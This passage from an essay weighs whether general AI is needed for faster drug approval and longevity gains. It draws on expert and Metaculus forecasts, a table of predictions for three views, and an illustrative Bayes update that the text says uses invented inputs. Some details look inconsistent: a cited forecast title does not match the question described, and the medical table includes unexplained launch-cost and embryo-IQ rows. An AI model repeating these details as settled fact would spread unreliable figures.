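A forecast that depends on general AI can test the claim more directly. Metaculus' *FDA-approved longevity diagnostic text by 2030* (2025) lists one on whether radical life extension will be widely available five years after general AI arrives. It stood at 50 percent in early 2025. To judge whether general AI is necessary, forecasters would also have to estimate the chance of the same treatments by the same date without it. An estimate of 45 percent would mean they think general AI hardly matters, while 2 percent would put them close to the AI-first claim. Only one of the two forecasts could ever be scored, because general AI will either have arrived or not.

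LEAP comes closer to asking such a pair of questions. In a summer 2026 survey, covered in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy, now 79, to be 85 in 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 95 if it is rapid. So the experts think AI matters a great deal, as the comparative reading of the AI-first claim says. But even with rapid AI progress, they expect a gain of about 16 years in the 77 years to 2100, compared with about 13 in the previous 77. Amodei's figure is 150. The ten-year gap between the experts' two forecasts may understate how much they think AI matters, because general AI could still arrive long before 2100 even if progress is slow until 2030.

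In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also asked experts what share of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI methods available only after 2022. A quarter of the experts said more than half, and another quarter said less than 10 percent. Knowing the actual share won't help us choose between the three views, because AI could discover every new drug without any of them reaching patients sooner.

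Questions can describe particular advances in AI instead of using the term "AGI". In a pilot survey, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what they would expect after several hypothetical advances in AI (METR, 2025). The same approach would work for medicine. For example, a panel could estimate how long phase 2 trials would take if AI could do all the paperwork.

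Panels have been too cautious about AI itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. That is a reason to expect general AI before the panel's median date of 2050, but not to expect faster medicine, because forecasts about ageing have usually been too optimistic.

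### What each view predicts

The next table gives numbers for the three views. The AI-first column assumes that general AI, as the panel defines it, has not arrived by the date shown. Its launch figures assume that costs fall slowly, by 2.9 percent a year. The lower launch figures follow the University of Cambridge's published forecast, with the 2035 figure placed between the values for 2030 and 2040. The other entries are rough estimates of what each view implies, and its supporters could reasonably change them.

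| Measure and year | AI-first, no general AI yet | Current tools are enough | Trials, rules and money set the pace | Separates the views? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch cost per kilogram, 2030 | $3,300 | $1,600 | $1,600 | Yes, AI-first from the others |
| Launch cost per kilogram, 2035 | $2,900 | $650 | $650 | Yes, AI-first from the others |
| Variation in IQ between siblings that embryo scores explain, 2030 | Under 15% | 20% | 20% if someone pays for the data | Yes, AI-first from the others |
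| The same, 2035 | Under 20% | 30% | 30% if someone pays for the data | Yes, AI-first from the others |
| First human dose to approval, 2030 | 8 years | 8 years | 8 years | No |
| First human dose to approval, 2035 | 8 years | 6 to 7 years | 8 years, less with reform | Weakly |
| Ageing trials, 2030 | No approved drug | No approved drug, but an accepted surrogate | No approved drug | Weakly |
| Ageing trials, 2035 | No approved drug | First approved drug | No approved drug without reform | Yes, current tools from the others |

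The baseline for the ageing rows is close to zero. The FDA's Steven Kozlowski said that no treatment is approved for ageing and that no biomarker of ageing is accepted as a surrogate endpoint, even under the lower standard of being "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit (Reagan-Udall Foundation, *Affecting the Aging Trajectory Public Meeting Summary*, 2026). The Buck Institute, an ageing research centre, wants to run the first trial that leads to an approval. In its plan, *Designing the First FDA Trial of a Gerotherapeutic Drug*, Newman and Stubbs (2026) admit that how to design such a trial is "still not obvious" after more than a decade of thought.

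The AI-first and trials columns are nearly identical in the medical rows, which is the main difficulty in telling the two views apart. On both views, medicine stays slow under present conditions, but they differ over what would change that. If reform made trials much faster before general AI arrived, that would count against the AI-first claim. The people who blame trials would have been wrong if general AI arrived in 2028 and drugs that entered trials in 2030 won approval a year later under unchanged rules.

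### One update by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should change our confidence in each view:

new probability = starting probability × chance of the observation if the view is right / total chance of the observation

Suppose that by 2030 AI designs most of the drugs entering trials, but the trials take as long as before. We give each view a starting probability of one third.

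| View | Start | Chance of the observation | Start × chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Current tools | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Trials, rules and money | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The fourth column adds up to 0.53, and dividing each entry by that total gives the updated confidence levels. Confidence in the AI-first claim falls from 33 to 13 percent.

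All of these inputs are invented, and a supporter of the AI-first claim would object to the 0.2. It is based on the assumption that AI able to design most new drugs is general AI, or close to it, and so should have sped up the trials as well. The supporter could reply that such AI is specialised, that general AI has not arrived, and that slow trials are what we should expect if the claim is true. With 0.8 in place of 0.2, the results are 0.36, 0.23 and 0.41, so the same observation slightly strengthens the AI-first claim. The definition of general AI therefore determines whether the observation counts for or against the claim, so people should fix the definition first.

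The result also depends on the starting probabilities. With the original inputs, someone who began with 60 percent on the AI-first claim and 20 percent on each of the other two would end with 30 percent on the AI-first claim and 25 and 45 percent on the others.

People would also have to agree on what "AI designs" means. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) says that no AI-discovered drug had won FDA approval by July 2026. The first approval will probably be disputed, as people already disagree about whether the label fits Takeda's zasocitinib, which beat an approved rival in a phase 3 trial in June 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. A usable rule, from a question copied in Mantic's *How many AI-generated drugs will be approved by the FDA*, is that AI must have designed the molecule itself, and using AI only to choose the target doesn't count.

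### How soon the answers can come

OpenAI puts the median time an innovative drug spends in clinical development at 8.3 years, so a typical drug approved at the start of 2030 entered trials in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. All three views therefore predict no change in trial times for drugs approved that year, and measuring those times would not help decide between the views. A better test is to time phase 2 trials that started in 2026 or later, which can finish before 2030.

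Each test has an earliest date of this kind, because an advance takes time to show its benefit.

| Test | First useful answer | What sets the date |
|---|---|---|
| Record before 2023 | Now for launch, about 2029 to 2034 for ER-100 | The remaining trials of ER-100 in glaucoma |
| Timing of stages | About 2028 for single stages, 2032 for whole projects | A biomedical project takes about six years |
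| Different rules | About 2028 for first doses, 2030 or later for approvals | Phase 3 takes one to four years, and the FDA then reviews the results |
| Dated forecasts | January 2030 for senolytics | The deadline in the question |

Evidence about ageing will come last. If a drug that slows ageing in 50-year-olds wins approval in 2035, its effect might not show up in death statistics until 2055 or later, though evidence could come sooner if regulators accept a surrogate measure. The question about radical life extension five years after general AI can't be answered until general AI arrives. That could mean 2033 by Legg's lower threshold and would mean 2055 by the panel's median date.
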